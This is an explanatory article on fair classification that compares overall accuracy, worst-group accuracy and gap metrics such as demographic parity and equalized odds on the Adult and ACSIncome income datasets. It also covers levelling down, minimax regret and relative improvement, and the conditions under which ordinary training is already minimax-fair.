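# Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy in fair classification: methods, metrics and comparisons on income data

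## Income prediction, demographic groups and the meaning of a trade-off

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that studies how a classifier's mistakes fall on different groups, such as women and men, or Black and White people. A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, for example by predicting whether a loan applicant will repay or default. Its builder usually fits it to past cases and judges it by its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. A classifier that is right about 86% of people may be right about 93% of one group and 83% of another, and a change to the training that raises accuracy on the second group may lower overall accuracy. If so, the builder faces a trade-off between overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the classifier gets wrong most often.

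Much of the research on this problem uses one task, predicting from a person's answers to a census survey whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Few people need the prediction itself, and Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, treat it as a stand-in for credit scoring because banks use much the same procedures to sort loan applicants. The census survey also records each person's income, sex and race, so anyone can check the errors for each group.

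### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

A binary classifier assigns each person to one of two classes, positive (here, an income above $50,000) or negative. Most classifiers first use a person's features, such as age, education and weekly working hours, to compute a score between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the person is a high earner. They then predict a high income if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces the number of predicted high earners.

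A confusion matrix counts a model's predictions in four categories, and it can be computed separately for each group. A true positive is a high earner whom the model predicts to be one, and a false negative is a high earner whom it predicts to be a low earner. A false positive is a low earner predicted to be a high earner, and a true negative is a low earner predicted to be one. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) reported the matrices by sex for a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. They used the 16,281 test cases of Adult, the older of the two standard income datasets. Test cases are not used in training.

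| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 325 | 2,062 |
| False negatives | 265 | 1,194 |
| False positives | 120 | 697 |
| True negatives | 4,711 | 6,907 |
| All | 5,421 | 10,860 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. It is 10.9% for women (590 of 5,421) and 30.0% for men. The true positive rate is the share of a group's high earners that the model correctly identifies, 55% for women and 63% for men. The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of a group's low earners that the model misclassifies as high earners, 2.5% for women and 9.2% for men.

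### What ordinary training minimises

Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss, a penalty for each prediction that grows with how wrong it is. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

(1/*n*) × [ ℓ(*y*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) + … + ℓ(*y*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ)) ]

where *x* stands for a person's features, *y* for the true label and ℓ for the loss. The simplest choice, zero-one loss, charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is just the error rate. It jumps rather than slopes, which makes it awkward to minimise, and logistic regression uses a smooth substitute that penalises a low score for a high earner and a high score for a low earner. Either way the sum contains no term for group.

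Group error is the same average taken over the members of one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) defines it as the expected zero-one loss for people in that group. Group accuracy is one minus group error. In the matrices above, the model classifies 5,036 of 5,421 women correctly (92.9%) and 8,969 of 10,860 men (82.6%).

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, with each group's share of the population as its weight. Women make up 33.3% of these test cases and men 66.7%, and

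0.333 × 92.9% + 0.667 × 82.6% = 86.0%,

which is the figure that Zhang and colleagues report for the whole test set. A small group therefore barely moves the total. Black people are about 10% of Adult and the three smallest race categories together about 5%, according to *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026). A model could lose ten points of accuracy on Black people and the total would fall by one. It could be wrong about every single member of the 5% and still score 95%. To ERM with zero-one loss, a change that corrects 100 errors in a small group and adds 101 in a large one is a change for the worse.

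A model can still predict well for a small group if the same features indicate high income in the same way for everyone, because a model that fits the majority then fits the minority too. Group size matters when the patterns differ and one model cannot fit both.

### The Pareto frontier

Every classifier that could be built from the available features can be plotted as a point on a graph, with women's error on the horizontal axis and men's error on the vertical axis. A classifier is on the Pareto frontier if no other classifier has a lower error for one sex and no higher error for the other. The frontier is a curve that slopes down from left to right. On it, reducing the error for one sex increases the error for the other. Away from it, the error for at least one sex can be reduced without increasing the error for the other, so a disparity in a badly fitted model does not prove that there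 is a trade-off.

Classifiers with the same overall error lie on a straight line on this graph. Adult has about two men for every woman, so a one-point rise in men's error raises overall error as much as a two-point rise in women's, and the lines fall one unit for every two units across. ERM's target is the point where the lowest of these lines touches the frontier. Minimax fairness means choosing the model whose highest group error is as low as possible, regardless of group size. That model lies where the frontier meets the diagonal of equal errors or, if they don't meet, at the end of the frontier nearest the diagonal. The logistic regression above is far from the diagonal, with an error of 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men.

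Researchers can only estimate the true frontier of overall against worst-group accuracy from the models they have trained. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, estimated such frontiers by fitting more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets. A comparison of a dozen models gives a much rougher estimate, and it may show a trade-off that would disappear if a better model were included.

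Three families of methods move a classifier to a different point on the trade-off between overall and worst-group accuracy. The first, reweighting, gives training examples unequal weight by group, or by group and label, before training starts. The second limits a disparity, meaning a difference between groups in some stated rate, either during training (constrained training) or afterwards by setting a separate threshold for each group (threshold adjustment). The third consists of minimax methods, which train for whichever group has the highest error or loss. Many papers instead sort methods by stage into preprocessing, inprocessing and postprocessing. Under that scheme, constrained training and minimax methods are both inprocessing.

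### The two datasets

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi donated Adult to a public archive in 1996. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page *Adult* (1996) gives its source only as "the 1994 Census database", which could mean several US Census Bureau products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) matched the dataset's columns one at a time against survey records and identified the source as the 1994 Annual Social and Economic Supplement to the Current Population Survey, a household survey. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives the month as March.

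Adult has 48,842 rows, one per respondent, and a fixed split into 32,561 training and 16,281 test cases. Becker kept people who were over 16, had an adjusted gross income above $100, worked more than zero hours a week and carried a survey weight above 1. People without work or income are therefore absent, and results on Adult do not speak for them. The fourteen features are:

- age, sex, race and native country;
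- education, once as a category and once as a number;
- type of employer, occupation and weekly hours;
- marital status and position in the household;
- capital gains and capital losses;
- the survey weight, an estimate of how many people the respondent stands for.

Researchers commonly discard the survey weight, as Zhang and colleagues did. The usual accuracy figures therefore count respondents equally and describe the sample, which is two-thirds male, rather than the American workforce. Deleting the sex column leaves much of the information about sex in the data, because the household feature includes the values "Husband" and "Wife".

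*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Adult dataset contains 32,650 men and 16,192 women. It has five race categories, which many papers collapse into White and non-White. Some researchers drop the 3,620 rows with missing values and work with 45,222 people, while others keep them or do not make their choice clear, so two papers "on Adult" may not use the same data. About 24% of people in the dataset earn more than $50,000. *FairTest* (2015), a paper on detecting bias in software, reports that 30% of men and 11% of women earn above this threshold, as do 27% of Asian, 25% of White and 12% of Black people.

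Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult, and built ACSIncome to replace it, but researchers still use Adult. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) criticize the field's reliance on it and a few other datasets, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls it arguably the most studied benchmark.

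ACSIncome draws on the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year and is legally mandatory. The nationwide file for 2018 has 1,664,500 rows. It includes people over 16 with income above $100 who usually work at least one hour a week, criteria similar to Adult's. Its ten features are age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, position in the household, weekly hours, sex and race, which has nine codes. Unlike Adult, it omits capital gains and losses. The label also differs slightly, since ACSIncome uses a person's total income, whereas the documentation of a sister dataset, quoted by Le Quy and colleagues, implies that Adult's label came from adjusted gross income, a tax concept.

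| | Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey year | 1994 | 2018 |
| People | 48,842 | 1,664,500 |
| Features | 14 | 10 |
| Share above $50,000 | 24% | 37% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "low" | 76% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 85% | 77.1% |

Accuracies in the two columns are not directly comparable. Logistic regression scores eight points lower on ACSIncome, yet it improves on the constant guess by 14 points there and by only 9 on Adult. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and are usually the strongest models on data of this kind, reach 79.7% on ACSIncome. Accuracy on Adult seems to have little room to improve. The University of Toronto's page *The Adult dataset* lists early programs with error rates as low as 14.05% (85.95% accuracy), and Ding and colleagues got 86.4% accuracy from boosted trees on their reconstruction of the data.

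The name needs checking too. Gardner and colleagues use an "ACS Income" task with 499,350 rows, 20 features and a cut-off of $56,000.

### Why accuracy is highest for women and Black people on Adult

On Adult, the standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate on Black people and 92.7% accurate on women, which implies about 81% accuracy on men. Ding and colleagues call the higher accuracy on Black people and women untypical, because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. Men, rather than women, are therefore the worst-off sex on Adult by accuracy, and a method that raises worst-group accuracy between the sexes makes fewer mistakes about men.

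The model is more accurate for women than for men because of where the income cut-off falls. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and the $50,000 cut-off was at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Few women in the data earn more than that, so predicting "low" for a woman is usually right. On the test cases of Zhang and colleagues, a rule that predicted "low" for everyone would be right for 89.1% of women and 70.0% of men. The fitted model adds 3.8 percentage points for women and 12.6 for men. Other cut-offs give different results.

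A short identity separates the two ingredients. For any group,

error = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

The overall error rate is 0.109 × 0.449 + 0.891 × 0.025, or 7.1%, for women and 0.300 × 0.367 + 0.700 × 0.092, or 17.4%, for men. If women kept their two error rates but had men's base rate, their overall error would rise to about 15%, and the gap between the sexes would shrink from ten points to about two. This comparison is artificial, since a model fitted to such a population would have other error rates, but it shows how much of the accuracy gap comes from the difference in base rates.

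The identity also explains how a group can have both a low error rate and a low chance of a positive prediction. The model misses 45% of the women who earn more than $50,000, compared with 37% of such men. Those 265 missed women add little to the women's error rate because it is averaged over all 5,421 women. The model predicts a high income for 8.2% of women and 25.4% of men, a wider relative gap than the one in actual earnings. If a lender acted on these predictions, a high-earning woman would be less likely to be recognized as a high earner than a high-earning man, even though the model is more accurate for women overall.

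The 0.5 threshold partly explains why models miss high earners. Take 100 people with identical features, of whom 40 are high earners. A good score for each of them is 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the model predicts "low" for all 100. That is the most accurate prediction possible from those features, but it misses all 40 high earners. The rarer high earners are in a group, the more of its members tend to have combinations of features like this one, where high earners are a minority. Across the whole Adult dataset, Besse and colleagues also found that all four kinds of model they tried, from logistic regression to a neural network, made more mistakes on high earners than on low earners.

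The same pattern appears for race. Ding and colleagues report that boosted trees correctly identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners in the reconstructed Adult data. In ACSIncome, which covers about 30 times as many people and comes from a survey 24 years more recent, the rates were 66.5% and 51.7%. The rate rose for both groups, but the gap between them widened from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points.

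It seems that a better method could remove only part of men's higher error. Chen and colleagues estimated the noise in Adult, meaning the error that even the best possible predictor would make from these features. One of their techniques, which uses each person's nearest neighbours in the data, gave estimates of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The difference is again partly due to base rates, because always guessing "low" is wrong for only about 11% of women, so the best achievable error for them can be no higher than that. Still, the estimates mean that no training method is likely to bring men's error down to women's without new features, and that equal accuracy for the two sexes would probably require making the predictions for women worse.

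The tendency to miss more high-earning women than men looks less like a fixed property of the data. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) without the sex column, and it still missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. The margins of error for these figures overlap, though results on Zhang and colleagues' larger test set point the same way. The gap was far bigger among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

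A weak model can even reverse the gap between men and women in the share of high earners it identifies. Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression was 78.6% accurate on Adult, about seven percentage points below Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression and little better than always predicting "low". It identified 32% of high-earning women and 30% of high-earning men.

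## Choosing a metric: gaps between groups or the worst group's accuracy

Anyone building a fairer income classifier must first decide how to measure fairness. Many researchers try to close the gap between groups in some rate, while others try to raise the accuracy of the worst-off group. These aims can lead to different models, and a model with no gap may be the worst one available for every group.

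### The metrics and their formulas

The usual gap metrics compare groups by accuracy, true positive rate, false positive rate or selection rate, which is the share of a group that the model predicts to be positive. For two groups, *a* and *b*, the metrics are:

- accuracy disparity = |accuracy(*a*) − accuracy(*b*)|
- demographic parity difference = |selection rate(*a*) − selection rate(*b*)|
- equal opportunity difference = |true positive rate(*a*) − true positive rate(*b*)|
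- equalized odds difference = the larger of |true positive rate(*a*) − true positive rate(*b*)| and |false positive rate(*a*) − false positive rate(*b*)|
- worst-group accuracy = the smaller of accuracy(*a*) and accuracy(*b*)

For equalized odds, some programs report the average of the two gaps instead of the larger one. The logistic regression on Adult whose confusion matrices Zhang and colleagues published has these values:

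| | Women | Men | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 82.6% | accuracy disparity: 10.3 points |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 25.4% | demographic parity difference: 17.2 points |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 63.3% | equal opportunity difference: 8.2 points |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 9.2% | equalized odds difference: 8.2 points |
| Lowest accuracy | | 82.6% | worst-group accuracy: 82.6% |

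Because the gap metrics are absolute differences, they do not show which sex a gap favours. Unlike the other conditions, demographic parity can fail even when every prediction is correct. A classifier that was right about every person in this table would have no gap in accuracy, true positive rate or false positive rate, but its demographic parity difference would be 19.1 points, the gap between the two base rates.

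With more than two groups, the gaps between pairs have to be combined into one number. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, write demographic parity and equal opportunity as equalities that must hold for every pair of groups. The matching disparity is the largest pairwise difference, which equals the highest group rate minus the lowest. The open-source fairness toolkit described in *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the differences over all pairs by default, and offers the largest difference as a separate option. If a model is 90% accurate on eight groups and 70% accurate on a ninth, the largest difference is 20 points, but the average over the 36 pairs is only 4.4.

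Splitting groups into smaller ones can lower worst-group accuracy and widen the largest accuracy gap, but it can never improve either, because a group's accuracy is an average over its parts. Results for two sexes are therefore not comparable with results for every combination of sex and race, even before considering the sampling error in small groups.

### Three models and three rankings

Suppose 80% of a population belongs to a large group and 20% to a small one, and a builder can choose among three models.

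| Model | Accuracy, large group | Accuracy, small group | Overall accuracy | Accuracy disparity | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 88% | 10 points | 80% |
| B | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0 points | 78% |
| C | 87% | 83% | 86.2% | 4 points | 83% |

A's overall accuracy, for example, is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%. A has the highest overall accuracy, B the smallest disparity and C the highest worst-group accuracy.

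Among 1,000 people, A makes 80 mistakes in the large group and 40 in the small one, while C makes 104 and 34. Moving from A to C therefore removes six mistakes in the small group and adds 24 in the large one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a judgment that may depend on how a mistake affects the person concerned. By worst-group accuracy, C is better, and it would score the same even if the large group's accuracy fell to 83%, which would mean 56 extra mistakes there instead of 24.

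A model with 83% accuracy in both groups would in fact tie with C, although C is plainly better. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, break such ties with overall error. They first find the lowest achievable value of the highest group error,

the minimum over models *f* of max(error₁(*f*), …, error_K(*f*)),

where K is the number of groups. They then choose, among the models whose group errors all stay below a limit γ, the one with the lowest overall error. Setting γ at the minimax value gives the best of the tied models. A somewhat higher γ gives up a little worst-group accuracy, sometimes for a large gain in the total.

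B is less accurate than A and C for both groups, so neither group gains accuracy from choosing it. It makes 220 mistakes per 1,000 people. It ranks first by disparity only because disparity measures the gap between the groups and not how accurate the classifier is, so 78% for both groups scores the same as 95% for both.

The example is extreme, but Diana and colleagues point out that, in general, a model with the same error *e* in every group leaves no group better off than a minimax model from the same set of available models, and may leave some worse off. If *e* were below the minimax model's highest group error, the equal-error model would have the lower maximum, which contradicts the definition of minimax. So *e* is at least as high as every group error of the minimax model.

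One experiment compared minimizing the highest group error (minimax) with equalizing errors across groups. It used COMPAS, a dataset of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The groups were defined by race and by sex, and both training methods used the same simple kind of model. The minimax model's group errors ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. The equal-error model had errors of 38% to 39% in all groups, so it was less accurate for every group. These are errors on the training data. In principle, adding mistakes to the minimax model's predictions for the better-served groups would equalize errors at about 32.5%. The equal-error method's errors were about six points higher than that, which suggests that the method, or the kind of model it had to use, was partly responsible.

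### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing a disparity by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Moving from A to B is even worse, because it harms both groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that training for equal rates commonly results in levelling down, usually without anyone intending it.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can flag more of the Black patients whose scores fall just short of the threshold, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point there are too many false alarms to flag more patients, and part of the gap remains. The hospital could still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low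 risk", but doctors would then miss more cancers among white patients and find no more among Black patients.

A program that maximises accuracy subject to equal rates will often take positive predictions away from the group with the higher rate, because this can reduce accuracy less than giving more positive predictions to the other group. Suppose the scores are correct probabilities. Changing the prediction for a person with a score of 0.51 from positive to negative lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.02. Changing it from negative to positive for a person with a score of 0.30 lowers it by 0.40. Once the program has given positive predictions to the people just below the threshold in the lower-rate group, it loses the least accuracy by closing the rest of the gap with negative predictions for borderline members of the higher-rate group.

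Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for this pattern on Adult. They ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, three times, equalising a different rate between men and women each time: the selection rate, the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of low earners that the model classifies correctly). In each run the lower rate rose and the higher rate fell, so men lost selections and true positives, and women lost true negatives. These losses alone do not prove levelling down, because the gains might have been impossible without them.

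Another experiment on Adult's training data suggests that men's loss of selections was avoidable. Mittelstadt and colleagues set separate thresholds for women and men and looked for the most accurate combinations. When they limited the gap in selection rates, the men's rate fell steadily as the gap closed. When they instead required a minimum selection rate for each sex, the women's rate rose until it met the men's, and then both rose together. For a given gap, the second approach typically lowers overall accuracy more.

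Whether it helps women is less clear. If the logistic regression in the table above selected women at the men's rate of 25%, at least 14 of every 100 women would be false positives, since only 11 are high earners. A false positive helps a woman if it brings her a useful loan, but harms her if she cannot repay it.

The case against levelling down has several parts:

- Where good predictions are valuable in themselves, as in medicine, it harms people for no one's benefit.
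- Taking something from one group rather than extending it to another can express indifference to both and feed resentment between them.
- It uses up the effort that could have gone into better data, more screening appointments or other real help for the disadvantaged group.
- It conflicts with most theories of distributive justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that want everyone to have enough.

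The first point draws on an intuition from moral philosophy that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for nobody. Worst-group accuracy fits this intuition because lowering a better-served group's accuracy never improves the metric. It also resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the worst off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with what they call minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a stated accuracy, selection rate or true positive rate, and require the builder to justify the level chosen. They also object to publishing only the gap between groups, because a smaller gap does not show whether one group gained or the other lost. Delaney and colleagues likewise recommend looking at the figures for each group.

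### When equality matters in itself

Some philosophers hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it helps nobody, but few accept this as the whole of justice. A more common reply to the objection that equalizing can help nobody is that equality has good effects or expresses something important, which comparing each group's accuracy leaves out. Mittelstadt and colleagues also present these defences of equality, but doubt that they often apply to machine learning.

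One such case is competition for a scarce good. Many American colleges have spent far more on men's sports than on women's and could not afford to give women the same amount, so equal treatment requires some cut to the men's budget. Cancer detection is different because a correct diagnosis for one patient does not prevent a correct diagnosis for another. But follow-up appointments may well be scarce, as may loans, jobs and school places.

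Bachmat and Livni Navon model a resource that only a fixed share of the population can receive, and that should go to people whose true label is positive. The max-min rule maximizes the number of successful allocations, relative to group size, in the group where it is lowest. They prove that this rule and equal opportunity choose the same allocation if the groups have equal base rates, every place is used, more places would help every group, and the allocation can treat each group separately. Delaney and colleagues similarly note that maximizing the lowest true positive rate under a firm cap on positive predictions makes the rates equal. Under scarcity, then, equalizing the groups and helping the worst-off group conflict much less, because a place taken from one group goes to another instead of being lost.

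This requirement can greatly reduce the total number of true positives if the model's predictions are much less informative for one group. For example, two groups of equal size and equal base rate might compete for 100 places, where half of the people selected from the first group are true positives but only a tenth of those from the second. To get the same number of true positives from each, about 17 places must go to the first group and 83 to the second. This yields about 17 true positives in all, compared with 50 if every place went to the first group. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that the ratio between these totals can grow without limit, and propose less strict rules. One of them, a version of proportional fairness, keeps at least about half of the achievable true positives for two groups of equal size.

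Gaps can also matter because they can express or reinforce unequal standing. On this view, large inequalities stop people from living together as equal citizens because they encourage servility in some and arrogance in others. A lower true positive rate for high-earning women than for high-earning men might be objectionable because of what it suggests about how a lender regards women, even if every applicant had a good chance of a loan.

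But the same concern can count against levelling down. In a case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1971, Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. The closure left all residents equally without public pools, but it still expressed contempt for Black residents. Benton County, Oregon, levelled down for the opposite purpose when it temporarily suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage. Gay and lesbian residents understood the suspension as support.

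These examples suggest that levelling down is defensible when it serves an identifiable purpose, such as sharing a fixed budget or forcing an institution to act. A training program that lowers one group's accuracy to satisfy a formula serves no such purpose unless its developer has one in mind. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention one possible example, in which developers deliberately hold back a model's performance for an advantaged group to stop a company from using it before it works for everyone.

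### Traps in worst-case metrics

Worst-case metrics also have problems, and the simplest arises when the builder uses the false positive rate instead of the error rate. A model that always predicts "no" is useless, but it minimises the highest false positive rate of any group because its rate is zero in every group. A builder might choose this metric for predicting reoffending, since a false positive can lead to an unjustified detention. On Adult, a model that always predicts "no" would identify no high earners, and its demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds differences would also be zero.

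Diana and colleagues therefore minimise overall error while capping the false positive rate of every group. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in the worst-off group. A cap of 5% raised overall error to 39%, and a cap of zero raised it to 44%. The results between the extremes are the most informative because they show how much overall error rises with each reduction in false positives. Minimising only false negatives has the opposite problem, since a model can eliminate them by always predicting "yes".

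Another trap lies in the definition of the groups. Researchers sometimes define them by sex and true label together, which gives four groups on Adult: high-earning women, high-earning men, low-earning women and low-earning men. Accuracy among high earners is the true positive rate, and accuracy among low earners is one minus the false positive rate. The logistic regression in the table above has these accuracies:

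| | High earners | Low earners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Men | 63.3% | 90.8% | 82.6% |

The same model has a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% when groups are defined by sex alone and 55.1% when they are defined by sex and label. The worst-off group is men in the first case and high-earning women in the second. Raising the first number means making fewer mistakes about men at any income. Raising the second means correctly identifying more of the women who earn above $50,000, which usually requires the model to predict "high" more often and so to make more mistakes about low earners.

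Delaney and colleagues report results on the Adult dataset for the second question. With ordinary training (ERM), boosted trees had an accuracy of 59.6% on the worst of the four groups and 86.6% overall on the test data. A minimax method raised worst-group accuracy to 77.9% and lowered overall accuracy to 84.1%. The groups are defined by both sex and label, so the 18-point gain does not measure the change in accuracy for the worse-off sex as a whole. The label is unknown when the model makes a real prediction, so nobody can tell which group a new applicant belongs to.

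Noisy labels cause a further problem. Suppose that a share *q* of the labels in a group are wrong at random, and that a model's true error there is *e*. The error that a researcher measures is

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*e*.

If a fifth of one group's labels are wrong and the model's true error on that group is 5%, the measured error is 23%. A second group with correct labels and a true error of 15% has a measured error of 15%. The first group therefore has the higher measured error, even though the model is more accurate on it. A minimax method would optimize only for the first group, although no model could bring that group's measured error below 20%, and allowing more errors in the second group would reduce it only slightly.

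Features that predict poorly have the same effect as wrong labels, so men may remain the sex with the lower accuracy on the Adult dataset whatever the model's builder does.

### Allowing for unequal difficulty

One correction is to compare each group with what is achievable for that group. Write R_g(*f*) for the average loss, or risk, of model *f* in group *g*, and R_g* for the lowest risk that any model of the same kind can reach when its builder cares only about that group. The difference is the group's regret, the price it pays for sharing a model with others. Minimax regret chooses the model that minimises the highest regret:

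minimise over *f* the largest value of R_g(*f*) − R_g*.

Label noise largely cancels out of regret because it also raises R_g*, so a group with noisy labels no longer dominates the metric just because its errors are unavoidable. But a point of regret still counts equally in every group, even if a good model can gain ten points in one group and only one in another.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure the gain as a fraction instead. They start from a simple baseline *f*₀ that uses no features, such as always predicting the average income or the more common class, and define the relative improvement of group *g* as

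ρ_g(*f*) = [R_g(*f*₀) − R_g(*f*)] / [R_g(*f*₀) − R_g*].

A ρ_g of 100% means the group does as well as it would with its own model, 0% means it does as well as with the baseline, and a negative value means it does worse than with the baseline. Maximin relative improvement chooses the model with the highest minimum ρ_g across groups. If the baseline is one of the available models, no group can end up below it, because choosing the baseline would give every group 0%.

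Their main example is a regression, which predicts an amount rather than a class. It uses data from the 2018 American Community Survey, the source of ACSIncome, to predict the logarithm of income for full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age is about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as white workers' incomes, measured by how much the best model for each group improves on the baseline.

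| Criterion | Relative improvement, white workers | Relative improvement, non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

Minimax regret leaves white workers with worse predictions than if the model had ignored age altogether. Suppose the possible gain is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers. At −74% of their possible gain, white workers are 1.74 units short of their best, and at 82% of theirs, non-white workers are 1.8 units short. The two regrets are nearly equal, which is what minimax regret aims for. If both groups got 57% of their possible gain, the shortfalls would be 0.43 and 4.3 units, and non-white workers would be much worse off in terms of regret.

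North Dakota is an unusually strong case. Han and colleagues made 400 comparisons between two groups, split by sex or by race, using each of four features separately in all 50 states. In 26% of the comparisons, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other, and in 27% the possible gains were roughly equal. When they used all four features together, white workers in North Dakota had about a third as much to gain as non-white workers, rather than a tenth, and in California the two groups had almost the same amount to gain. The criteria will therefore probably differ less for a model with a full set of features, though they may still differ.

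A rough calculation for Adult shows that which group is worse off can depend on whether we measure regret or relative improvement. Always predicting "low" gives an error of 10.9% for women and 30.0% for men, and the logistic regression reduces these to 7.1% and 17.4%. If the best achievable errors are the midpoints of Chen and colleagues' noise estimates, 5.5% for women and 14.5% for men, then men are worse off by regret (2.9 points, against 1.6 for women), but women are worse off by relative improvement (70%, against 81% for men). The noise estimates are too wide to support either ranking, and they refer to the best predictor of any kind rather than the best logistic regression.

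That uncertainty is a weakness of both corrections, because they depend on an estimate of each group's best achievable risk. It is most serious for relative improvement when a group has little to gain, since a small error in the denominator then changes the ratio a lot. Han and colleagues' guarantee for their method on finite data gets weaker as the smallest possible gain shrinks.

There is also a moral objection to using regret or relative improvement. If the available features describe one group badly, its best achievable risk is high, and a model can score well on either metric while making many mistakes about that group. Plain worst-group accuracy reflects those mistakes, and reporting it may prompt someone to collect better features. Han and colleagues recommend their criterion for cases where groups differ a lot in how predictable they are, and do not claim that it is always right.

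### The question behind each metric

For an income classifier, the metrics correspond to these questions:

| Metric | Question |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | What share of all predictions is right? |
| Accuracy disparity | How far apart are the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy? |
| Demographic parity difference | Does the model predict a high income equally often in every group, whatever people really earn? |
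| Equal opportunity difference | Do high earners have the same chance of recognition in every group? |
| Equalized odds difference | Is that so, and do low earners also face the same risk of a wrong "high" prediction? |
| Worst-group accuracy, by sex | How accurate is the model for the sex it gets wrong more often? |
| Worst-group accuracy, by sex and label | How accurate is it for the worst-served combination, such as high-earning women? |
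| Highest regret | How much does any group lose by sharing a model instead of having its own? |
| Lowest relative improvement | What fraction of its possible gain over a simple guess does every group receive? |

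## Checking whether overall and worst-group accuracy conflict

Raising worst-group accuracy often does not reduce overall accuracy. The two goals conflict when one model has to treat people from different groups alike even though the same features predict different outcomes in those groups. A flexible model that can tell the groups apart usually avoids this conflict. Requiring equal rates across groups, however, can reduce accuracy no matter how good the model is.

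### A toy case

Suppose each person has a single feature, which is 1 for half of each group and 0 for the other half. The label always equals the feature in the larger group, which makes up 80% of the population, and is always the opposite in the group that makes up the other 20%.

A model that sees only the feature can copy it. It is then right about everyone in the large group and nobody in the small one, and its overall accuracy is 80%. It can also randomise. If it copies the feature with probability *p* and reverses it otherwise, its accuracy is *p* in the large group and 1 − *p* in the small one, and overall it is

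0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

ERM sets *p* to 1. Minimax training sets it to 0.5, which gives both groups 50% and lowers overall accuracy by 30 points.

If the model also takes group membership as an input, it can predict the feature's value for the large group and the opposite value for the small one, which classifies everyone correctly. The Pareto frontier then shrinks to a single point with no errors in either group, so overall and worst-group accuracy no longer conflict.

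In this population, adding a column for the group helps only if the model can let the feature's effect differ between groups. Logistic regression gives each column one weight, so a group column can raise or lower the scores of a whole group but cannot reverse the effect of the feature within it. When fitted with both columns, it gives a score of 0.8 to everyone whose feature is 1 and 0.2 to everyone else, and it is still wrong about the entire small group. A decision tree that splits on the feature and then on the group makes no mistakes, and neither does a logistic regression with an extra column for the product of the two.

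### When ordinary training is already minimax

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, proved a general version of this result. Their theorem has two conditions:

- **Recoverable groups.** Some function in the model class identifies each person's group from the features. This holds trivially if group is one of the columns.
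- **An expressive class.** If two models are in the class, so is the model that uses one of them for the members of a group and the other for everyone else.

If both conditions hold, ERM's training loss in each group is as low as any model in the class could reach for that group alone. ERM therefore has the same worst-group loss as a minimax model.

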